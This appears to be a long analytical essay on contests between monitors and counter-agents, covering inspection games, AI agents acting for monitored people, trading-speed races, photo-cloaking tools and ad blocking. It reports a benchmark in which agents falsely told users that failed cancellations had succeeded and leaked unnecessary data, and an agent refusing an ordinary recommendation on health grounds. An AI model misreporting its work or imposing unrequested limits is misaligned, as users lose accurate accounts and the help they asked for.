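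That is a good answer for a bank that can spread a bad month's losses over the year, but a poor one for a hospital whose systems fail at the peak of a cycle. Ishikawa and Fontanari found that heavy penalties leave average crime unchanged but can produce cycles in which almost everyone offends at the peak.

In small populations, chance can end the cycle. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors. Crime usually died out when penalties were very heavy or only just above the gain from crime, and it was most likely to take over when penalties were in between. But the simulated citizens only copy each other, so once the last offender stops, nobody can reintroduce crime. Someone can deploy a new counter-agent without an example to copy, so I would not count on contests between agents ending this way.

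Trained AI agents can also cycle through tactics without settling. In the simulated battles of *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), attackers learned to go around the defenders, who learned to spread out. The attackers then changed formation, and the defenders began to concentrate their fire. The defenders' survival time rose and fell with these changes, so the new tactics affected results. However, the designers wanted continual change because it kept both sides learning. A company that runs a fraud detector doesn't want continual change and would be happy to stop at an acceptable result.

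These cycles give some support to Li's view that such races never converge. Li's example is spam on a small hobby forum, where spammers adapt to each new filter within weeks. But if the forum's owner updates the filter as often as the spammers change their messages, readers may see about the same amount of spam every month. Both sides would then be adapting without escalating, though one would have to count the spam and the hours spent filtering it to know.

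### Stable for whom?

An equilibrium takes no account of people who aren't players, and in the basic inspection game that includes everyone who is honest.

Suppose each inspection also wrongly flags 5% of the honest people it covers, and that these false alarms do not harm the monitor. Out of 1,000 people, a monitor with perfect detection catches 10 violators and flags about 10 honest people. At d = 0.5 it catches 20 and flags 18, and at d = 0.2 it catches 50 and flags about 38. (These figures ignore the fact that false alarms make honesty slightly less worthwhile.) All three outcomes are stable, and the harm to honest people gives the monitor no reason to move away from any of them.

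Making the monitor pay for its mistakes would have limited benefit. If it had to pay 20 for every false alarm, violations at d = 1 would nearly double, to 9.5%, because inspecting would be worthwhile only if more people cheated. The inspection rate would stay at about 20%, since it depends on the violators' stakes, but real monitors would probably inspect less, given that Rauhut's inspectors responded to their own incentives. Honest people would at least be compensated if the money went to them. A more accurate monitor would avoid this trade-off.

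A low violation rate is also poor evidence of success when the monitored behaviour is legitimate. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish inspection games, in which the monitor enforces an agreed rule, from searches in which the other side has every right to escape, as a submarine does from a destroyer in war. Much of the behaviour that companies monitor is closer to the second kind. If an insurer's software treats expensive but valid claims as suspect, patients may stop making them. The number of suspect claims would then fall and stay low, and the insurer could present this as a reduction in fraud.

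The settling view can survive this objection, because it predicts where contests end up and doesn't require the outcome to be good. AI agents in a simulated market have also settled at a harmful point. A harmful routine is at least easier to study than a race, since an overseer can measure it, change one of the payoffs and see what happens. But someone has to do that work, and the two sides have little reason to invite an overseer in once their contest has settled.

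## The case for giving monitored people agents of their own

Holders of the third view care less about where a contest ends than about who has the software to enter it. They argue that institutions already act through software, and that a person without any can do little but accept the result. If a loyal agent lets that person respond, the contest that follows may be an improvement even if it wastes some effort.

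Kapoor and colleagues distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one side, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker, who deals with both. They describe today's large platforms as go-betweens that serve themselves. Because these companies already have the users and the data, Kapoor and colleagues expect them to supply most AI agents too, and expect those agents to watch people more closely and make it harder to switch to a rival. An agent advocate would be a representative, running on the user's own device or in a private, encrypted part of the cloud. An advocate isn't always a counter-agent. For example, one that compares prices doesn't evade or contest anything until a shop tries to block it.

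### What a person cannot do by hand

An insurer or a bank knows its own rules and sees thousands of cases, while a customer sees only the decision in their own case. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, expect agents to narrow this information gap by comparing the small print of many companies and noticing when many people have the same complaint.

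In the earlier dispute over invoices, getting an equally good agent raised what the weaker company kept from 0.8 to 20. Total spending rose too, but people who favor giving monitored people their own agents would say that spending had been low because one side had given up.

Formal appeals don't solve the problem if they take more effort than they are worth. Suppose a bank wrongly charges a customer 40, and an appeal has a 60% chance of success. The appeal is worth 24 on average, so a customer who would rather lose 24 than spend an evening on it will drop the matter. The bank then keeps the money from most of its mistakes and has little reason to look for them. If an agent can write the appeal in a minute, the customer has reason to file it, and the bank has more reason to look for its mistakes. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026), a study of complaints about US financial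 firms, cites evidence from Sang and Bae that consumers increasingly use ChatGPT to draft such complaints.

Appeals can also help people who never make one, because they expose a monitor's errors. One of the monitors in the inspection game flagged 38 of 1,000 people, and 18 of those 38 were honest. If only two of the 18 appeal, an overseer who counts successful appeals will think about 5% of the flags were wrong. If all 38 people appeal and reviewers judge every case correctly, the overseer learns the true figure, 47%. But reviewers then have to read 38 cases instead of two, including 20 from people the monitor rightly flagged.

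### Is the agent loyal?

None of this works if the agent serves somebody else. Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody has worked out how to make agents loyal, and that a company that starts out building advocates may later change course. The law does little to prevent this. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) notes that current rules do not require companies to disclose when an agent's developer has interests that conflict with the user's. Loyal Agents' *Observable Contractual Loyalty* (2026) surveyed the consumer terms of leading AI models and found none that expressly accepted a duty of loyalty.

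Liu (2026), in *SovereignPA-Bench*, measured how loyal agents are to their users. The agents made bookings and cancelled services for a simulated user on a simulated platform that tried to steer them. To succeed at a booking, an agent had to choose the right option, share only the necessary data, ask permission where the user wanted it to, and report truthfully. The success rates of seventeen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, ranged from 2% to 82%. Adding two "recommended" fields to a form raised the share of cases in which agents gave away an unnecessary detail from 2.4% to 58%. In 184 of the 440 cases where the platform obstructed a cancellation and the agent failed to complete it, the agent told the user it had succeeded. A false report like this leaves the user worse off than having no agent, because the user stops checking.

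The test left out the strongest commercial models and limited how much the others could reason before acting, so people may be able to get better agents than those tested. The more faithful models also asked fewer unnecessary questions, so users may not have to choose between a loyal agent and a convenient one.

An agent can also take loyalty too far. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) discusses an agent that refuses to recommend a vape because vaping is unhealthy. A monitored person who uses such an agent is supervised by it as well as by whoever was already monitoring them.

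### What the monitors can say in return

The monitors' best argument is that screening protects people other than the organization that does it. Fraud that a bank misses can raise costs for honest customers, and a ride-hailing company that can't identify violent passengers leaves its drivers to deal with them. In the inspection game, a counter-agent that halved the chance of detection doubled the rate of violations.

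Pattison and colleagues accept much of this. They would let platforms restrict agents to prevent fraud, protect other people's privacy, limit server load or reserve a support group for humans. The platform would have to point to a concrete risk and choose the least restrictive remedy, and protecting its market position would not be a valid reason. In their example, an AI agent began editing and creating Wikipedia pages in March 2026, and the site later banned it. One such agent was manageable, but hundreds could overwhelm the volunteers who review changes.

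Another problem with secret counter-tools is that they give the most help to people with the most to hide. An honest claimant gains only protection from false alarms, while a dishonest one gains the value of the claim. If enough people use them, the monitor's owner may stop trusting the evidence that honest people relied on.

Something similar has happened with job applications, even though the tool was neither secret nor against the rules. When the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com gave some workers a program that writes cover letters, the letters became better tailored to the jobs, but the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52% (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025, *Signaling in the Age of AI*). Employers paid more attention to work histories instead, which presumably hurts newcomers who have none. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) estimated what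 would happen if employers could no longer learn anything about ability from written applications. They would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This estimate assumes an extreme case, and the switch to work histories should soften the effect, but it shows how a tool that helps each applicant can make the whole process less fair.

### Better agents for better-off people

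In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) say access to agents can be unequal in whether people can get one at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. They expect most people to have access to basic agents but the most valuable uses to remain unequal, because companies will charge more for better planning, more reliable performance or large teams of agents.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In some versions of the market, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker AI model. For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. People with the weaker model rated their deals as equally fair. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once the analysis allowed for sellers' asking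 prices, so people couldn't make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions. The gap could be larger or smaller where more is at stake than in these small trades between colleagues.

Whether unequal agents defeat the argument depends on who the person's opponent is. Suppose the weaker party in the invoice dispute can afford only a second-rate agent, whose moves cost twice as much as its rival's. That party keeps about 6, much less than 20 but far more than the 0.8 it kept without an agent. A mediocre agent can therefore still be worth having against an institution. But when two applicants compete for one job, an agent that only one can afford leaves the other worse off than if both had applied by hand. The case for advocates is therefore strongest in disputes over a bill or a decision, and weakest where monitored people compete for a fixed number of places.

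Kapoor and colleagues suggest that users could tell their agents to deal only with agents of equal capability, which might also limit an arms race. This could work between a private buyer and seller. But it's hard to see why an insurer with a better agent would agree to it, or how a patient could refuse to deal with the insurer.

### Who moves last

Even a loyal and capable agent can lose because of the order in which the two sides move. The clearest example is Fawkes, a program that makes barely visible changes to people's photos before they post them online. The changes were designed to make face recognition systems trained on those photos fail to recognise the person later. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested Fawkes and a similar program, LowKey. An ordinary system misidentified people protected by the programs 55% to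 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else.

But the user has to choose a disguise before posting the photo, and the company that copies the photo can choose its training method afterwards. When the researchers trained a system with these disguises in mind, it recognised protected people as accurately as everyone else. A company could also wait for a newer system. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and by March 2021 it was ineffective against a new one.

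Updating the program didn't solve the problem. A later version of Fawkes fooled one system every time when people used it on all their photos, but only 6% of the time when they had disguised half of them with the original version. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that this contest can't become an arms race, because users can't take back photos that a company has already copied. The user loses, so the contest doesn't settle into a balance of cheating and checking either.

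Later work has mostly found the same weakness elsewhere. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that popular tools for stopping AI from copying an artist's style gave "a false sense of security". According to *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026), general progress in image models threatens many other kinds of protection. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed five families of image protection in *Adversarial Attacks for Good* and found that developers had tested most of them mainly against opponents who adapted little or not at all.

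Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful about the approach as a whole. They argue that AI models will keep responding to details that people don't notice, so new disguises should remain possible. These may protect future photos, but not those already copied. Some researchers now build the protection into the image model itself, as *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) describes, but this works only if whoever controls the model leaves the protection in place.

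The order is reversed when somebody hides from a street camera, because the camera's owner has already chosen a system and the person can try a different disguise tomorrow. Ad blockers have a similar advantage, because their developers can respond to each new script. A student who disguises an AI-written essay is more like the person posting a photo, since the university can keep the essay and check it again with next year's detector. The advantage depends on whether the evader can revise the disguise and whether the monitor can keep the old data.

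An honest appeal is much less vulnerable to this problem, because it doesn't rely on the monitor's ignorance. For example, a prescription that explains a positive drug test is still valid after the laboratory buys better equipment.

### Contesting in the open and hiding

The argument for advocates therefore supports openly contesting a monitor's decisions more strongly than hiding from it. Differences in information and speed are a reason for both, but only contesting decisions exposes errors. If the 18 honest people in the earlier example had hidden successfully instead of appealing, the monitor would have flagged only the 20 guilty people and would have appeared to an overseer to make no mistakes.

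Pattison and colleagues want agents to identify themselves and the people they act for, and platforms to disclose which agents they block and why. Where a human visitor could remain anonymous, an agent would only have to show that somebody had authorised it. But this openness currently has drawbacks. Chen and colleagues found that many websites turn away agents that declare themselves, and Amazon has sued Perplexity over its shopping agent.

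Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in the US Senate in July. His office's *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026) would let people appoint an agent to act for them on large platforms "on the same terms as a user". Only agents registered with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would get this access, according to a summary from his office. An agent would then gain more by registering than by posing as a human, provided that the commission could tell loyal agents from disloyal ones.

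Artists could make a similar move from disguising their pictures to bargaining over their use. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* proposes agents that negotiate payment and credit for individual creators. It counts about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies as of April 2026, but raises the concern that individual creators are missing out. An agent that makes small deals cheap enough to negotiate could help them in a way that disguising their work has not.

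Openness also has limits. Appeals inform an overseer only if somebody has time to read them, which may become a problem as patients and insurers both automate their arguments over bills. Some people have nobody to appeal to, or would bring on the harm they fear by coming forward. Protesters at Standing Rock, for example, could hardly have asked the police to correct a list of who was there. Gig drivers who use apps to screen job offers are a less clear case, because the apps may help them refuse bad work without giving them any say in how the platform sets its terms.

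## The case for changing the rules both sides play under

A better agent can win its principal a larger share of whatever the two sides are fighting over, but it doesn't remove the incentive to fight. As long as somebody gains by being first or by filing more documents, somebody will pay for software that does it. People who take this view focus on the rule that creates the incentive rather than on either side's agent. Their best-documented case is high-speed share trading, where researchers have measured the race to trade first and some exchanges have changed their rules to stop it.

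In this contest, one firm's software posts prices and another's looks for prices that are out of date, and many firms run both kinds. Nobody is under surveillance the way an insurance claimant is, but both sides are automated, each improves in response to the other, and both depend on a system that somebody else runs.

### Why being first pays

A dealer on a stock exchange offers to buy shares at one price and sell them at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, called the spread. Most large exchanges trade continuously, handling messages one at a time in order of arrival. When a related price jumps, such as that of share-index futures in Chicago, the dealer's prices are out of date. The dealer tries to cancel them, while other firms send orders to trade at the old prices before the cancellation arrives. Traders call this sniping, or latency arbitrage.

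Suppose a dealer is offering 1,000 shares at 100.01 when news arrives that makes each share worth 100.10. Ten firms, including the dealer, see the news at the same moment and have equally fast machines. The dealer tries to cancel and the other nine try to buy. Each of the ten messages is equally likely to arrive first, so the dealer escapes one time in ten. Otherwise the dealer loses 90 to a rival, which makes the dealer's average loss 81. If this happens once for every 100 ordinary trades of the same size, the dealer has to charge ordinary investors an extra 0.81 on each of those trades to cover the loss.

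Now suppose one of the nine rivals buys a faster machine and wins every race. The others have to match it or drop out. Once all ten have the new machine, each again wins one race in ten. The prize is still 90, because it depends on how far the price jumped, so the faster machines have only shortened the race. Firms have paid for microwave links, undersea cables and space on exchange roofs, and races once timed in thousandths of a second now come down to millionths or even billionths.

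In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blamed the design of the exchange and proposed frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at once at a single price.

Under that rule, the same news usually arrives well before the next auction, so the dealer has time to withdraw the old price. A rival that is 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) faster than the dealer gains an advantage only if the news arrives so late that the rival's message reaches the auction in time and the dealer's doesn't. That window lasts 10 microseconds, which is one ten-thousandth of the tenth of a second between auctions. Even then, if several rivals get their orders in, they have to outbid each other for the same 1,000 shares, which pushes the price up towards 100.10 and gives most of the gain to the dealer.

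### Measuring the races

Budish and colleagues had estimated that one such trade, between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index, was worth about $75 million a year. Nobody knew the total value of all such trades, because ordinary market data leave out failed orders, which are needed to identify a race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses data that include these orders. Britain's financial regulator obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015. The roughly 2.2 billion messages include the error messages sent to firms whose orders arrived too late.

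They counted a race when four things were true. At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and in the same direction. Either all of them were trying to trade, or some were trying to trade and others to cancel. At least one succeeded and at least one failed. The participants also acted at the same time, meaning that the second message arrived too soon to be a reaction to the first, within a limit that averaged about 200 microseconds.

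An average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Six firms won 82% of the races, and the most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the losing message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's system reversed the order. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the day for each of these shares but accounted for 22% of the value traded.

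The average race was worth only about £2, but together the races cost investors about 0.4 pence for every £100 traded. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating them would cut the cost of trading by 17%, with estimates from 7% to 42% under stricter and looser definitions of a race. At the London rate, races in share trading worldwide would be worth about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

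The global figure is rough, since it assumes that other countries' markets work like London's did in 2015. It also includes all the money that firms compete for, some of which they keep as profit, so it doesn't measure how much they waste on cables and engineers.

### What happened when exchanges changed their rules

The best evidence on batching comes from Taiwan's stock exchange, which matched orders in an auction every five seconds until March 2020. According to the Taipei Times (2020), it was the only major market to do so throughout regular trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared 100 large Taiwanese shares with similar Korean ones before and after the switch to continuous trading. Dealers' losses to better-timed orders rose by 36%, much as the theory predicts. But the part of the trading cost that covers dealers' other expenses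 and profits fell by 11%, so the overall cost to investors rose by only 5%, and it did not rise at all for the less heavily traded shares.

Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) used Hong Kong for comparison and reached the opposite conclusion, that continuous trading had narrowed spreads and made prices more stable. Citadel Securities, a leading high-speed trader, has an obvious interest in the answer. The switch also coincided with the start of the pandemic, so any comparison is fragile. Indriawan and colleagues' result looks more reliable because it held with or without the most turbulent months. But the effect is modest, and it comes from auctions spaced fifty times as far apart as those Budish and colleagues suggest.

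Other exchanges have tried a smaller change, the speed bump. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a coil of fibre-optic cable that delays them by 350 microseconds, as Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel's Petition Against IEX Options* (2026) describes. During the delay, IEX's software checks whether prices on other exchanges are moving and updates its own faster. Trading is still continuous, but posted prices can be updated before incoming orders reach them, and the delay is far longer than the margin by which traders usually win races in London. In May 2026 a federal appeals court upheld regulators' approval of an IEX options market that works the same way. The court was deciding whether the regulator had acted lawfully, so its ruling doesn't show how much investors will save.

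Cboe, another American operator, won approval in 2021 to hold periodic auctions on one of its smaller exchanges, alongside continuous trading. Periodic auctions also run in Europe. Indriawan and colleagues warn that the effects of these auctions are hard to isolate, because traders can move between venues.

### Kinds of rule change

Batching removes the reward for outdoing the other side. So does allocating places by lottery, or paying a hospital a fixed sum per patient so that it gains nothing by arguing over each item on a bill. This approach suits contests in which the effort produces nothing of value. A lottery for jobs would end the gaming of applications, but it would also stop employers from choosing the better worker.

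When a prize is meant to serve a purpose, a rule-maker can award it for something harder to fake. In *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 websites whose agents compete to answer users' questions. A user's agent chose among the sites from short, self-written profiles. When a tenth of the sites could rewrite their profiles, those sites gained 49% more exposure and users got worse matches. The profiles then barely changed, leaving users with the worse matches. Guo and colleagues then had the platform give credit for answers that had proved useful before, and pass over sites that had revised their profiles but repeatedly failed to deliver. Matches became better than they had been before any rewriting, and the share of unsupported claims fell by 44%.

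A rule-maker can also *publish the criteria*, so that honest people know what to do and what to appeal against. The risk that others will game the criteria is small where people can't alter the data, as Cofone and Strandburg argue, and large where the proxy is easy to fool, such as a step counter.

*Moving liability* changes who pays when something goes wrong. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine booking agents that reserve tables nobody will use, and restaurants that respond by overbooking. A deposit would shift the cost of an unused table to the person whose agent booked it. Liability can also fall on the monitor, as it does when banks have to refund fraud victims. Suppose the monitor in the inspection game bears only half the loss from each missed violation, and a new law makes it bear all of it. Its loss per missed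 violation rises from 20 to 40, and the violation rate falls from 5% to 2.5%.

*Limiting the rate of moves* works well in the invoice dispute. A cap of 25 moves each, a tenth of what the agents made, would let both companies keep 47.5 instead of 25, before the cost of the agents. A company with no agent facing a rival that has one would gain even more, keeping 25 instead of 0.8. But a cap may also block useful moves. In a theoretical model of trading, *Frequent batch auction versus continuous time auction under order cancellation* (2025) found that banning traders from cancelling orders made the market worse, presumably because dealers need to withdraw old prices.

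Finally, a rule-maker can *require disclosure*, for example by making agents identify whom they act for or making exchanges keep records of failed orders. Aquilina and colleagues note that most regulators don't collect those records. Disclosure alone doesn't change the prize, but other rules depend on it, because a rule-maker can't cap a company's moves without knowing which moves are the company's.

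### Objections to redesign

People who do well under the present rules will defend them. In trading, these include the exchanges, which earn more when volume rises, as it did in Taiwan after the switch. They also include Citadel Securities, which handles about 30% of American options volume, according to InvestmentNews' *Citadel loses SEC fight as appeals court upholds IEX options trading speedbump* (2026). Citadel fought the IEX options market in court and lost, so resistance can fail when a regulator is willing to act. But the ruling came more than ten years after IEX first proposed its speed bump, and it only allows one more venue to slow orders down and requires nothing of the others.

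Resistance may not be the only reason batch auctions have spread slowly. Jagannathan, a finance professor, finds that auctions a minute apart would make crashes less severe, but notes that batching has not caught on and asks what academic research may be missing. Two possibilities are volatility, which was worse under batching in the model of order cancellation, and the offsetting costs in Taiwan. The slow spread is therefore weak evidence that vested interests are blocking a good idea. Regulators could learn more by randomly assigning some shares to batch auctions and comparing them with the rest.

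A second objection is that people will game the new rules too. Trivedi and colleagues note that AI systems can change in days, while laws and habits take months or years, so a rule aimed at a particular tactic may be out of date before it takes effect. Rules that remove the reward should last longer, because people gain nothing from finding a new tactic. Under batching, traders can still race to get orders in just before each auction, but the race is rarely worth running when auctions are a tenth of a second apart. It could become worthwhile again if exchanges held auctions too often. Guo and colleagues' result is less reassuring, because their websites' agents could not see how the platform chose among them and could only rewrite profiles. Real agents might learn to fake a record of useful answers.

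New rules can also favour one group of insiders over another. Citadel Securities' lawyer told the court that the IEX rule "discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). The judges rejected the claim of unfair discrimination. Still, a speed bump helps traders who post prices and disadvantages those who take them, and a rule-maker must be able to explain why that is fair. The justification here is that dealers lose money to sniping and recover it from investors.

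The hardest objection to answer is that some contests have no common rule-maker. An exchange can change its own rules, and a regulator can change them for every exchange in a country, but nobody has that power over two states whose agents attack each other's networks. Even in trading, the United States had 16 stock exchanges and more than 50 other venues when Aquilina and colleagues wrote, so a race that ends on one venue can continue on the others.

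Sometimes one side can reduce what the other stands to gain without anyone else's agreement. A bank that stops its agents from making irrevocable payments, as Nagaraj and Lee suggest, leaves attackers less to steal, wherever they are. An insurer can't do the same because it has to keep paying claims. A website that depends on ad revenue can't either, but the browser's maker can change the rules for both sides.

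## Who controls the software both sides run on: ad blocking

Google earns most of its money from advertising. It also makes Chrome, the most widely used browser, and sets the terms on which ad blockers run in it. On 31 August 2026 Google removed uBlock Origin and every other extension of the same older type from its extension store. Two years earlier, uBlock Origin had more than 34 million Chrome users. Owning the host layer has not so far been enough for Google to end effective ad blocking in Chrome.

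### Lists of ads and lists of detectors

EasyList and similar lists of known ads, called *filter lists*, use two main kinds of rule. One makes the browser block requests to addresses that deliver ads. The other hides any part of a page with a name typical of ads, such as "Ad3Right". Neither depends on what the ad looks like, so a site can defeat a rule by moving the ad to a new address or renaming that part of the page, and somebody then has to write another rule. Storey and colleagues counted about 660 updates a month to EasyList in 2015. Volunteers added about 21,600 rules that year and removed about 10,000.

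When websites began using bait scripts to detect ad blockers, volunteers wrote filter lists against the scripts too. The rules in these lists stop the scripts from loading or hide the warnings they trigger. In *The Ad Wars*, Iqbal, Shafiq and Qian (2017) tested two such lists on the 5,000 most popular sites. One list had rules matching something on 8.7% of the sites and the other on 0.4%, but nobody had updated the first since November 2016. Another volunteer project later took over its rules.

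Early counts of the bait scripts differ widely. In 2016, Nithyanand and colleagues reported them on 6.7% of sites, or 335 sites, with 12 suppliers, several of them advertising businesses. Their method could find only scripts that several sites shared, and only six sites reacted visibly to a blocker. Two years later, in *Measuring and Disrupting Anti-Adblockers Using Differential Execution Analysis*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues loaded each of the 10,000 most popular sites with and without a blocker and compared the paths its code took. On 30.5% of sites the paths differed, which meant the code had probably noticed the blocker. When they checked about 1,000 of these sites by hand, more than 90% gave visitors no sign that they had noticed. Some of these switched to other ads or reported the blocker to their own servers.

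Much of the rise from 6.7% to 30.5% in two years probably comes from the better method rather than from escalation. *Investigating the effectiveness of web adblockers* (Drazner, Jonker and colleagues, 2019) provides more direct evidence, from daily checks of the same 5,000 sites for 120 days in 2017. EasyList's rules became about 0.13% less effective per day, losing roughly a tenth of their effect in 75 days, and then seemed to level off. The levelling off is uncertain because the mix of rules under observation changed at about the same point. Rules against bait scripts showed no clear decline, though there was little data on rules more than about 45 days old. Most rules kept working for months, but would have been useless within weeks if sites had responded to every new rule at once. Many sites therefore either didn't notice the rules or didn't think a response was worth the trouble.

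Sites did escalate somewhat by using a wider variety of detection scripts. A 2016 study had found sites sharing a small number of scripts, but in early 2017 Storey and colleagues found 40 different ones on 50 sites. They suspected that sites had started writing their own to stay off the lists.

### Four states and three contests

Storey and colleagues argued that a reader and a website are always in one of four states. In state 1, the ads are visible. In state 2, the blocker hides the ads and the site hasn't detected it. In state 3, the site has detected the blocker and can withhold the page or ask the reader to turn the blocker off. In state 4, the blocker has disabled the site's detector as well as the ads. The site is ahead in states 1 and 3, and the reader is ahead in states 2 and 4.

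Each side can move the pair from one state to another, which produces three separate contests.

| What they contest | The site's move | The blocker's move |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising ads (states 1 and 2) | Make ads look like ordinary content | Recognise them anyway |
| Noticing the blocker (states 2 and 3) | Check whether ads have disappeared | Make the page appear untouched |
| Disabling the detector (states 3 and 4) | Disguise the detecting script | Find the script and switch it off |

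There is no fifth state because a browser extension has more privileges than a website's code. The site's script can't alter the extension that rewrites it, so the site can only disguise the script better and return to state 3.

This limits the kinds of move but not the number of rounds. One programmer could spend years disguising a script while another kept finding it. To argue that a contest would end, Storey and colleagues needed a reason why one side had a lasting advantage. They offered two, both favouring the blocker.

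The first was that the user controls the browser, so the blocker can use it to deceive the site. Their prototype left the ads on the page, covered them with blank boxes, and changed 40 browser functions that scripts could use to find the boxes. It went undetected on all 50 sites they tried. But this kind of blocker has to let the ads load, because the site's server would detect if the browser never requested them. In a survey that Iqbal and colleagues cite, 43% of users had installed a blocker because ads were too many or too disruptive, 30% to avoid malware and 6% to protect their privacy. Covering ads after they load helps the first group but does little to prevent malware or protect privacy.

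The second reason was that American and European rules against misleading advertising require companies to make clear what is an ad. Software that examines a page the way a person does should therefore be able to recognise ads too. A site can rename a box in minutes, but it can't easily stop labelling its ads. A second prototype looked for the word "Sponsored" on Facebook and correctly identified all 50 ads in a sample.

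### Whether software can see what people see

Facebook had already shown how much a company could gain by disguising ads. On 9 August 2016 it made the code for its ads look like the code for ordinary posts. Adblock Plus, a popular blocker, found a flaw in the disguise within days, but Facebook fixed it. The following year, Adblock Plus still couldn't block ads in Facebook's main feed. According to Storey and colleagues, the change contributed to 22% growth in desktop advertising revenue, worth about $1 billion a year.

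Blockers then began to look for the "Sponsored" label, as Storey and colleagues had suggested. *AdVersarial* describes how Facebook responded by scrambling the code that produces the label, so that people still saw the word but the blocker couldn't find it in the code. Facebook also planted bait in ordinary posts, so that a blocker might hide something the reader wanted to see. None of this broke the rule that people must be able to recognise an ad, because the rule doesn't require ads to be recognisable to software. Not every ad followed the rule, and 37 of the 173 ads that Storey and colleagues examined on news sites had no label.

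A blocker could examine a picture of the finished page instead of its code. *AdVersarial* tested seven programs that recognise ads or their labels in images, and fooled every one with changes too small for people to notice. Some changes hid an ad, while others made the program mistake ordinary content for an ad, which a site could use to detect the blocker. In one demonstration, a picture posted by one Facebook user caused the blocker to hide a different user's post, an example of harm to a third party.

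The site has the advantage because its operators can download the blocker and test disguised ads against it for as long as they like, while the blocker has to identify the ads on each page as it loads. The blocker's developers can release an update, but the operators can then test their ads against that too.

These laboratory attacks targeted the image recognition models of 2019. Newer models recognise far more, and *AdVersarial* acknowledged that software might one day see as well as people do. But a blocker would have to run such a model on the reader's computer without slowing the page, and Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of image protection, expected AI models to keep reacting to details that people miss. The legal requirement gives blockers something to look for, but this is a much smaller advantage than Storey and colleagues hoped.

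### Google changes what Chrome allows

Storey and colleagues acknowledged that their other premise was not certain, because browser makers funded by advertising might not welcome ad blockers. They expected user demand to keep at least some browsers supporting them. Google announced its change to Chrome the year after their paper.

Every Chrome extension has a file called a manifest that sets out what it may do. Under version 2 of the manifest, a blocker could examine each request from a page as it happened and decide whether to stop it. Under version 3, the blocker gives Chrome a set of rules and Chrome does the blocking. *Privacy vs. Profit* (Lukic and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports that each extension may have up to 30,000 predefined rules, less than half as many as EasyList contains, and that all of a user's extensions together may have 330,000. It also reports that Chrome shuts down an extension's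 background process after 30 seconds without activity, so a blocker may have to restart before it can respond.

Google says the change protects users. An extension that can read every request can also steal passwords, and some extensions have turned malicious. Makers of ad blockers say the change makes their products less flexible and slower to block new ads. Both could be true, and nobody outside Google can tell how much its advertising business influenced the decision.

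According to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, all Chrome users had lost the older extensions by July 2025, but some people kept them running by changing hidden settings. Gangwar (2026), in *Chrome users are losing their best ad-blocker*, reported in June that Google had started removing those settings. CyberInsider (2026) confirmed that the store removed the remaining extensions on 31 August. According to Keverenge (2026), in *Chrome's ad-blocking champion gets one last update before the curtain falls*, a Chrome developer gave three reasons: the difficulty of maintaining old code, security concerns and bugs.

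Ad blockers had no way to respond within Chrome. They had been able to override websites only because the browser allowed it, and Google could withdraw that permission from all of them at once.

The effects extend to Edge, Opera, Vivaldi and Brave because they run on Chromium, the same open-source software as Chrome. Their makers can keep supporting the older extensions, but Gangwar doubts all of them will in the long run, since Google no longer maintains the code those extensions need. Microsoft has announced Edge will drop them, and Vivaldi has said it effectively has no choice. Brave now distributes uBlock Origin itself. Firefox, which has its own engine, still offers uBlock Origin and has set no date for ending support.

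### Why the ads didn't come back

Lukic and Papadopoulos tested how the change affected blocking. They used four popular blockers, Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock, each in versions for the old and new systems. Ten copies of Chrome visited the same sites at the same time. Eight had one blocker each, one had all four new versions together, and one had no blocker. Each copy accepted cookies, scrolled down the home page and recorded the ads and trackers that loaded. The researchers did this five times, starting in May 2025, and got usable results for 924 popular sites.

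The old versions blocked an average of 1.46 ads per site and the new versions 1.42, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation from those figures, the data also fit a true loss of up to about a tenth, so the study rules out a collapse but not a small decline. The new versions blocked about 1.8 more trackers per site, but the whole gain came from Stands and Adblock Plus, whose makers may have improved their products. AdGuard and uBlock blocked about as many as before, so the gain doesn't show that the new system is better at blocking trackers.

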